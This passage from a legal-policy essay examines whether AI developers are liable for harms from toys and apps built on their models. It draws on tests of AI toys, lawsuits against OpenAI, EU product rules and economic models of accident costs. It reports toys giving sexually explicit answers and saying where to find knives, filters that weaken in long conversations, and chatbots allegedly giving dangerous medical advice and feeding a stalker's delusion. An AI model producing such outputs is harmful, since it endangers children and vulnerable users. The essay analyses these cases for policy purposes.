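At least five toys on sale online were advertised as using Google's Gemini despite Google's ban. OpenAI had said that toy companies were responsible for keeping minors safe from unsuitable content. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, objected that developers had not released child-safe versions of their own chatbots, yet let anyone with a credit card use the same technology to make a product for children. In the same month, two U.S. senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate toy companies and noted that OpenAI had warned that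 ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026), from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

OpenAI can fairly reply that a toy company knows its users are four years old, while the developer sees only text. But this limitation makes it more important for the developer to find out which customers make toys. In the exploding solvent case, the Massachusetts court let a jury consider whether Union Oil had asked about its buyer's safety practices. Anthropic's questions show that a developer can easily ask, although an app builder can lie and PIRG's test did not establish what Anthropic does with the answers.

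Problems with the toys persisted. Common Sense Media (2026) judged 27% of outputs in its tests of AI toys inappropriate for children, and advised parents not to give such toys to children aged five or under. In November 2026 PIRG tested seven toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that a panda from GoLabs and a bunny from Alilo gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. The bunny had failed the year before, and Alilo had promised a rigorous review. Kumma had improved and now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

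Kumma's improvement suggests that an app builder can make a toy considerably safer, which supports developers who rely on app builders. But developers can't assume an app builder will do so, even after bad publicity, as the bunny's second failure suggests. Neither result shows how much of the danger came from the model, since the toys may have used different models, instructions and filters. PIRG reported no injuries, and its researchers were trying to make the toys fail.

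Shops and lawmakers have since acted without waiting for developers. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys PIRG had criticised, according to Belsky's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (2026). Her later report, *When a toy becomes a friend* (2026), says a new California law will pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16. Daily Voice reports that more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys. Their letter mentioned a plush bunny for ages three and up that could connect to ChatGPT.

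### What a developer can see and stop

OpenAI could suspend FoloToy because the toy sent each child's words to OpenAI's servers. This arrangement, called hosted access, is the usual way of selling the strongest models. A developer can instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers.

| How the app builder gets the model | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
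|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The app builder's instructions and users' messages, unless a contract or privacy rule limits this | A single reply, the app builder's account, or the model for everyone |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | The same, and the examples used for the extra training | The same, and the fine-tuned version |
| Open weights | Almost nothing after the download | Only the release of later versions |

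Hosted access gives the developer much more knowledge and control than GE had. If a customer's instructions tell the model that it is a cuddly toy for toddlers, software could detect that on the first day. OpenAI told PIRG that it runs automated classifiers to help prevent people from using its services to harm minors. A plaintiff would want to know what those classifiers had flagged in FoloToy's account before PIRG published its results.

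Some customers have good reasons to limit what developers can see. A hospital or law firm that builds on a hosted model may insist that the developer keep no record of its conversations. A developer that agrees to this can more reasonably leave supervision to the customer, but it can still ask what the customer is building.

Fine-tuning can help or hurt the developer's case, depending on who does it. An app builder that trains a model to be more seductive has changed the part the developer supplied, and may have weakened its safeguards. But if the developer's staff chose the training examples or ran the training for a particular product, the developer may have substantially participated in that product's design.

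Suppliers of open weights come closest to GE. They cannot monitor a toy company they don't know about, and an app builder can remove the model's safeguards without telling them. But lack of control answers only the claim that the developer participated in the product's design. If the model was defective when the developer released it, and the app builder used it unchanged, the first part of section 5 still applies. A developer also can't recall a downloaded model or be sure of reaching the people who have it. Its best chance to warn them is on the download page, so it needs to test the model before offering it for download.

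### Whether a usage policy is a warning

Developers usually inform app builders mainly through a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses. Most also publish documents describing what a model can do and how it performed in tests.

A policy can help a developer in court. GE told customers in its shipping documents that each user "should make his own tests" to decide whether the silicone suited its purpose. In Benke, the court held that this statement fully alerted implant makers to their responsibility. A developer could point to a similar clause telling app builders to test the model with their own audience.

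But GE won partly because its silicone was not inherently dangerous and its buyers knew how to test it. Benke also found no sign that warning implant makers about the hazards GE knew of would have changed how they used the material. A toy company might well have acted differently if a developer had told it that the model's safeguards weaken in long conversations. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI should have disclosed this about ChatGPT, and PIRG observed a similar weakening in the two toys that failed.

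Benke mentions a case that is closer to that problem. Propane has no natural smell, so suppliers add an odorant to make leaks noticeable. The odorant can fade, and a federal appeals court held that a propane supplier had a duty to warn about this. Everyone knew that propane burns, and the danger at issue was that the safety feature could stop working without anyone noticing. An app builder may likewise know that chatbots sometimes give bad answers and still rely on a filter that works only for the first ten minutes.

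A rule against endangering minors tells an app builder what result to avoid but not how the model might produce it. The rule may even be falsely reassuring when the developer adds that it monitors compliance. A usable warning would state how often the model gave harmful answers to simulated children, how the rate changed as conversations grew longer, and which instructions or filters reduced it.

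The developer is usually the only company that has this information. *The Buck Stops Here* acknowledges that a supplier may lose the protection of section 5 if it knows much more than the product's maker about the risks of a particular use, or if the maker is clearly ignorant of them. A small toy company would fit that description better than McGhan did. Publishing the test results in a 200-page document might be enough for a bank with its own AI specialists, but a developer that knows its customer makes toys should send it the relevant page.

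Even if a developer gives an app builder a perfect warning, it may not be able to trust the builder to act on it. A company whose companion app earns money from long conversations has a reason not to tell users that long conversations are risky. After PIRG's reports, a developer would also struggle to argue that it had no reason to doubt toy companies.

### Europe's rules for parts and models

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether a company sells it on a disc or runs it on a server. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet interpreted its rules on AI. It also covers medically recognised harm to psychological health, which matters for injuries from chatbots.

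Under the Directive, a part can be intangible. The maker of a defective part is liable if the part made the finished product defective and the product's manufacturer had integrated it or agreed to its integration. The injured person need not show that the part's maker participated in the design, and can claim the full amount from either company. The part's maker has a defence if the defect is attributable to the finished product's design or to instructions from its manufacturer. A model developer would presumably argue that the toy company's instructions caused the defect, and the outcome would again depend on whether the danger came from the model.

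Warnings would help the developer less than they might in California. According to the Directive's preamble, information supplied with a product can't make an otherwise defective product safe. National courts can also order companies to disclose evidence, which would give a family a better chance of finding out what a developer's tests had shown. Courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

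The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a toy company puts such a model into a toy, the company, not the volunteers who wrote the software, is liable for the result. A large developer that releases open weights as part of its business could not count on this exemption.

The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to inform the companies that build on them. Since August 2025, a developer releasing a new model has had to give these companies enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. The minimum contents include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, its acceptable use policy and some information about its training data. The list does not expressly include tests with simulated children or long conversations, though a known weakness with children or in long conversations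 is surely a limitation. Many open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

A developer that follows the AI Act will have a record of what it told an app builder, and that record could also help it in a California court. But if the developer knew about a serious weakness and left it out of the documentation, the record would help an injured child's family instead.

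### A case against a toy company's supplier

*Garcia* would have been a difficult test case even without the settlement, because the parties disagreed about whether Google had supplied a model. A better test case would involve a toy or companion app that clearly used a developer's hosted model. A court could then decide whether the model itself was defective, and whether running it for the app builder amounted to substantial participation in the product's design. If the component parts rule did not protect the developer, a jury would have to decide whether the developer's usage policy had adequately warned the app builder, and whether the developer had reasonably relied on the app builder to do the rest.

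Experiments could answer the factual part of this sooner. Researchers could hold 1,000 scripted conversations with a model given only a plain instruction to talk to a four-year-old, then repeat them with each of several toys that use the model. If the model gave harmful answers in 80 conversations and every toy did so in 70 to 90, the danger would appear to come from the model. If the model gave harmful answers in only five and one toy did so in 80, that toy's maker probably introduced most of the danger. Developers could test the model this way before selling access to toy companies, and send them the results.

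## What each rule gives developers reason to do

A developer that finds a dangerous tendency in its model can correct it once for every customer, while each toy company or hospital has to guard against it separately. That difference matters in the economics of accident law. Guido Calabresi, one of the field's founders, argued that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to avoid it. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, think this principle favors holding AI providers liable, since users often can't tell whether a system is defective, or change it if it is. They acknowledge that providers may resist liability because they cannot foresee how customers will use their systems.

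Two parties can often each prevent part of the harm. For example, a developer can make a diagnostic model more reliable, and a hospital can check its advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell to argue that exempting either party from liability gives that party a reason to spend too little on safety. It adds that current rules tend to expose the person who approves a system's last step to liability, rather than whoever designed the memory feature that caused the error.

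Courts do not decide cases this way. In the Massachusetts solvent case, Marshall thought it was a mistake even to ask jurors which company was in the best position to warn. The economic argument is more useful for choosing between rules, because it predicts what a developer would do under each.

### A fix that costs $500,000

In an invented example, 1,000 deployers use the same model. Each has a 1 in 200 chance every year of an accident that does $1 million of harm to a patient or pupil. The expected annual harm is $5,000 per deployer, or $5 million in all. The developer can spend $500,000 on better training to cut the total by 60%. Each deployer can spend $1,000 on supervision to cut its own share by 30%.

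Suppose that sending deployers a notice ends the developer's liability. The developer sends the notice and does nothing else. Each deployer spends $1,000 on supervision to avoid $1,500 of expected harm. Supervision costs $1 million in total and $3.5 million of harm remains, so the overall cost is $4.5 million. If the developer alone had acted, training would have cost $500,000 and $2 million of harm would have remained, for an overall cost of $2.5 million.

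Having both the developer and the deployers act would be wasteful, because after the better training, supervision would cost each deployer $1,000 and prevent only $600 of harm. But if supervision cost $500, the cheapest outcome would be for both to take care, at a total of $2.4 million. Whether one party or both should act therefore depends on figures that a legislature or court will seldom know.

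### Would deployers pay for the fix?

Informed, solvent deployers would soon pay more for a safer model to avoid the $4.5 million outcome. Under the notice rule, each expects to pay $4,500, of which $1,000 is for supervision and $3,500 is for claims. If the developer used the better training, each deployer could drop the supervision and expect to pay only $2,000. Each would therefore pay up to $2,500 extra for the model, and the developer needs only $500 from each to cover its costs. The developer would make the fix and raise its price, even though the law does not require the fix. This applies the economist Ronald Coase's argument, which Gabison and Xian also discuss, that contracts can move a risk to the right party once the law has made clear who bears it at the start.

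The bargain fails if deployers underestimate the risk. A deployer that thought its expected harm was $800 a year would value a 60% reduction at $480 and refuse to pay $500. The developer's tests may be the only good evidence of the true figure, but under the notice rule the developer has little reason to share the results unless they help to sell the fix.

It also fails if deployers cannot pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a deployer has $100,000 in assets and no insurance. It can lose no more than that, so its expected cost from an accident that does $1 million of harm is $500 a year instead of $5,000. The fix is worth $300 to it and supervision is worth $150, so it buys neither. If all 1,000 deployers were in this position, the harm would stay at $5 million, and each injured person could recover at most a tenth of their loss. Hay and Spier (2005) reach the same conclusion in general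 terms in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*. When users of a dangerous product can pay for the injuries they cause, they take proper care and demand safe products, so the law doesn't need to hold the manufacturer liable. When they can't pay, they take too little care, and manufacturers have no reason to make up for it.

Even rich and well-informed deployers may fail to agree. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a developer that decides how much to spend on safety and then negotiates a separate fee with each of several competing customers. A safer model benefits all of them, but the developer recovers only part of that benefit in fees, so it may spend less than the customers would collectively be willing to fund. In the invented example, the fix saves deployers $2.5 million, and the developer would have to recover at least a fifth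 of that to break even.

An appendix to Tsoy's paper shows that if a regulator merely moves part of the existing liability from customers to the developer, the developer charges higher fees and spends exactly as much on safety as before. This is Coase's argument again, and it counts against developer liability only if customers already bear the full cost of accidents. Moving liability away from a customer that could never have paid is different, because the developer then faces a cost that only the victims were bearing.

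Parents are in the worst position to bargain. The mother in the hypothetical case did not negotiate a price with the developer and could not estimate the risk to her child.

### When deployers can prevent more

Different figures could just as easily favour relying on deployers. Suppose that each deployer can prevent 80% of the harm for $500, perhaps by having a nurse see certain patients whatever the model advises, while the developer can prevent only 10% for $500,000. If the deployers act, they spend $500,000 and $1 million of harm remains, so the total cost is $1.5 million. If only the developer acts, the total cost is $5 million, the same as if nobody acted.

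| Who takes care | Developer has the cheap fix: care + harm | Deployers have the cheap fix: care + harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 + $5.0m = $5.0m | $0 + $5.0m = $5.0m |
| Deployers only | $1.0m + $3.5m = $4.5m | $0.5m + $1.0m = $1.5m |
| Developer only | $0.5m + $2.0m = $2.5m | $0.5m + $4.5m = $5.0m |
| Both | $1.5m + $1.4m = $2.9m | $1.0m + $0.9m = $1.9m |

A rule that made only the developer liable would work badly here. The developer would gain nothing by spending $500,000 to prevent $500,000 of harm, and deployers would have no reason to spend even $500 on a precaution. The developer could offer each deployer a discount for taking the precaution, but it would have to check that they took it. Letting the developer rely on deployers is simpler and cheaper, provided the notice tells them which precaution to take.

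### How developers would probably respond

If any notice ended its liability, a developer would want the broadest notice it could write. A statement that the model may be wrong about anything takes little effort to write and would cover every accident. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model at issue in many of the lawsuits, carried a label much like that. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), it read "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." The complaint alleges that a user named Scott repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was certain he did not need a doctor, and later suffered a catastrophic medical episode.

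Small customers would bear much of the risk. A large hospital group can demand test results and an indemnity, while a three-person app builder usually has to accept the standard terms. Pressure on such customers may not lead the developer to do more. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator that sets a low safety standard only for companies that adapt a general-purpose model. The model's developer can then spend less on safety because those companies must still reach the standard, and the finished product can end up less safe than with no rule at all. Suitable standards for both the developer and the adapting company avoid this and can leave both better off.

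Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to the earlier model's cost assumptions and simpler treatment of competition. Neither work can show how much a real developer would cut back, because both are theoretical and a legal minimum standard differs from liability for accidents. But they do give reasons to doubt that pressure on customers alone will lead developers to do enough safety work.

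A rule that depends on what the developer knew could discourage developers from looking for danger. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a user who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. A complaint described by Michigan Public (2026) alleges that a safety team urged OpenAI to notify the authorities, but that the company's leaders only deactivated the account and failed to act when the user opened another. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), newer suits allege that officials responsible for public relations overrode the team. OpenAI has said the conversations did not meet its threshold for telling the police. Lawfare describes that threshold as evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others.

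A company that never scanned conversations for violence would have had no such warning to ignore. But California law limits the advantage of ignorance, because a supplier must warn of dangers it could have known about. A developer that is liable for the harm itself, whatever it knew, also has good reason to test. In the example where the developer has the cheap fix, finding it would save $3 million in claims.

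Developers have reason to write better documentation if courts give them credit only for specific information, and to vet their customers if courts ask whether it was reasonable to trust those customers. The present uncertainty about which rule applies has not been enough to make vetting standard practice, as PIRG's sign-up tests showed.

Making the developer liable for everything would raise its prices. In the example with the cheap fix, it would have to add about $2,500 to each deployer's bill, $500 for the training and $2,000 for the remaining harm. That is less than the $4,500 each deployer would otherwise bear. But real deployers differ in risk, and a library that uses the model to sort its catalogue might pay the same surcharge as a companion app. Hay and Spier warn that if the safest customers are also the most sensitive to price, they leave first, and the extra liability can do more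 harm than good. Their argument assumes that a manufacturer can't tell its customers apart. A developer that asks customers about their products and can see how they use the model could charge the companion app more.

### Withdrawal from risky uses

A developer can also stop serving a risky market, or say that it has. OpenAI's October 2025 policy barred tailored medical advice without a licensed professional, and the company later released ChatGPT Health. According to Tech Justice Law, OpenAI has acknowledged that more than 230 million people a week use its chatbot for medical advice. A ban in the terms of use may shift blame to users without changing what they do.

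Lawsuits led suppliers of medical implant materials to limit their sales. When the maker of a defective jaw implant went bankrupt in 1990, injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. DuPont usually won, but it and other large suppliers stopped or restricted sales to makers of permanent implants. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that implant patenting fell markedly relative to patenting of other medical technologies. In 1998 Congress passed a law that protects many suppliers of implant materials from such suits.

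This is good evidence that suppliers respond to lawsuits over their customers' products, even lawsuits they expect to win. It is less clear that AI developers would do the same. Implants were a tiny market for the polymer companies, so they lost little revenue by leaving. Some AI developers' main business is general-purpose chatbots, and they would be much more likely to abandon a small market such as toys than that business. A fall in patents does not show whether patients were worse off overall, since some of the missing implants might have been dangerous.

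Insurers have also begun to withdraw cover for some AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A deployer whose policy has such a clause may have to pay claims from its own assets, which would put many small companies in much the same position as the deployer with $100,000. The notice rule would then leave more victims without compensation.

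Insurers have a particular reason to be wary of AI. They can insure 1,000 hospitals against unrelated mistakes because only a few will have an accident in any one year. But if all the hospitals use the same model, a faulty update could injure patients at many of them in the same week. The new clauses are evidence of that worry, but they do not show whether insurance makes developers more or less careful.

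### The legal risk of offering alerts

American law does not generally require people to rescue strangers. But someone who chooses to provide a protective service must run it with reasonable care, and can be liable for negligent undertaking if they don't. Under section 324A of the 1965 Restatement, a careless provider is liable only if the carelessness increased the risk of harm, the provider had taken over a duty that somebody else owed to the victim, or the harm happened because someone relied on the service.

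Reliance is the most natural basis for a claim about alerts. Suppose the mother in the invented case links her account to her teenager's, reads that the developer will contact her about signs of acute distress, and stops asking each evening how the teenager is. A reviewer then leaves a flagged conversation unread for two days. She is worse off than if the developer had offered no alerts, because then she would have kept asking. Her claim would be much weaker if she had never asked.

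The doctrine could discourage a developer from offering alerts. Suppose 100 teenagers with linked accounts reach a crisis, and alerts bring timely help to 60 of them. In ten of the other families, the parents had been watching less closely because they trusted the alerts. The developer has done far more good than harm, but those ten families could sue if it had run the system carelessly, and helping the other 60 would not reduce its liability. If it faced no liability for having no alerts, a cautious lawyer might advise against offering them.

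Recent complaints against OpenAI use the doctrine differently. In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, which Tech Justice Law filed in July 2026, Lines, a 34-year-old man who survived a suicide attempt, brings the claim only against Sam Altman personally. The complaint alleges that Altman, who was not expected to do the safety work on GPT-4o, took charge of it and cut months of checks to a few days so that OpenAI could release the model a day before a competitor's. It alleges that by doing so he increased the danger to users and took on a duty that OpenAI owed them. It doesn't base the claim on anybody's reliance. One paragraph refers to "Sam's death", although Lines is alive, which suggests that the lawyers had used the same claim in another case.

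If that claim succeeded, executives would have a reason not to override their safety staff, but they could also become reluctant to take over safety work that was going badly.

Whatever their legal basis, other complaints criticise protective systems that OpenAI chose to run. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports on a suit by a woman identified as Jane Doe. She alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it. The Winters complaint objects even to messages that gave crisis or emergency information, alleging that they created a false impression of safety while ChatGPT kept giving dangerous advice.

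However, OpenAI has been sued even where it offered no alerts. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died by suicide in July 2025, before OpenAI offered parental alerts. Her mother sues for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, but not negligent undertaking, and stresses that OpenAI never notified Alice's family or a crisis service. Gonzalez Rogers likewise let claims proceed against social media companies over the lack of notifications to parents. If a developer can be liable for having no alerts, then in the example of the 100 teenagers it could face claims from all the families without alerts, and from at most 40 with them.

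OpenAI's conduct also suggests that lawsuits need not lead companies to drop these services. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Altman apologised for not alerting the police. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI promised to better detect people who return after a ban and to periodically review the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. The company was under intense public pressure, so a smaller developer under less scrutiny might choose differently.

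Developers can reduce their risk of liability by describing their alerts accurately. A parent who has read that an alert may take hours or never come has less reason to stop paying attention, and a weaker claim against the developer if she does. Advertising alerts as a safety net encourages parents to rely on them, and that reliance can make the developer liable.

### Rules between the extremes

Most American courts already let juries divide fault between several parties. Even a small share can change a company's behaviour. In *Webb*, the Supreme Court of California left standing an asbestos broker's 18% share of the fault. If the developer in the worked example expected to pay for 18% of all harm, the $500,000 fix would save it $540,000, so it would make the fix. If deployers had the cheap precaution instead, they would still pay for most of the harm and would still take the precaution.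 Shared fault therefore produces the cheaper outcome in both versions of the example, and nobody has to decide in advance who should act.

It does so by a narrow margin. If its share were below about 17%, the developer would not make the fix. Juries set the shares after the accident, and a developer that had sent a warning could expect them to be lenient. If the warning cut its expected share to 10%, the fix would save it only $300,000, and it would send the warning instead. Courts that want safer models therefore have to be careful about how much credit they give for warnings.

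Another rule would give the developer credit only when it can prove that a specific warning reached someone able to act on it. If deployers have the cheap precaution but only half of them read an emailed notice, the total cost is $3.25 million. If the developer required a named person at each deployer to confirm the instructions, and 90% then followed them, the cost would fall to $1.85 million. Confirmation would be worth up to $1,400 per deployer and should usually cost far less. Confirmation would also have exposed the out-of-date alert contact alleged at Emma's school.

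Even a confirmed warning is a poor substitute for a fix that only the developer can make. When the developer has the cheap fix, the total stays at $4.5 million even if the warning is delivered perfectly. This rule works better if the credit applies only to claims about warnings, not to claims about design.

For deployers that can't pay a claim in full, Hay and Spier propose that the manufacturer cover the shortfall. A deployer with $100,000 would pay the first $100,000 of a $1 million claim, and the developer would pay the other $900,000. The developer would expect to pay $4,500 a year for each such deployer, so it would have reason to spend $500 per deployer to prevent 60% of the harm. The rule also ensures that victims receive full compensation.

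This rule does less to make poor deployers careful. If the cheap precaution were theirs to take, it would cost each of them $500 and save them only $400. Hay and Spier accept this as unavoidable because manufacturers typically can't control how people use a product after buying it. A developer that runs its own model has more control. It could pay deployers to take the precaution, require them to carry insurance, or close the accounts of those that did neither. Small companies might object that this would let large developers decide who may enter the market.

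*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes rewarding developers for their own conduct rather than for informing others. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that volunteered to meet a heightened standard of care, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. This would give developers more certainty than jury verdicts do and, unlike a notice rule, would require real safety work.

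Ball's protection would depend heavily on what counts as misuse. OpenAI has already blamed Adam Raine's death on his misuse of ChatGPT, and if a court accepted that description, the protection might defeat a claim like his parents'. Certifiers would also have a reason to be lenient because they would compete for developers' business, though Ball includes safeguards against this. If certifiers tested how a model treats a distressed teenager over several weeks, they could get developers to make fixes that no parent could have negotiated. But if they only checked whether a developer had published a safety guide, developers would have the same incentives as under the notice rule.
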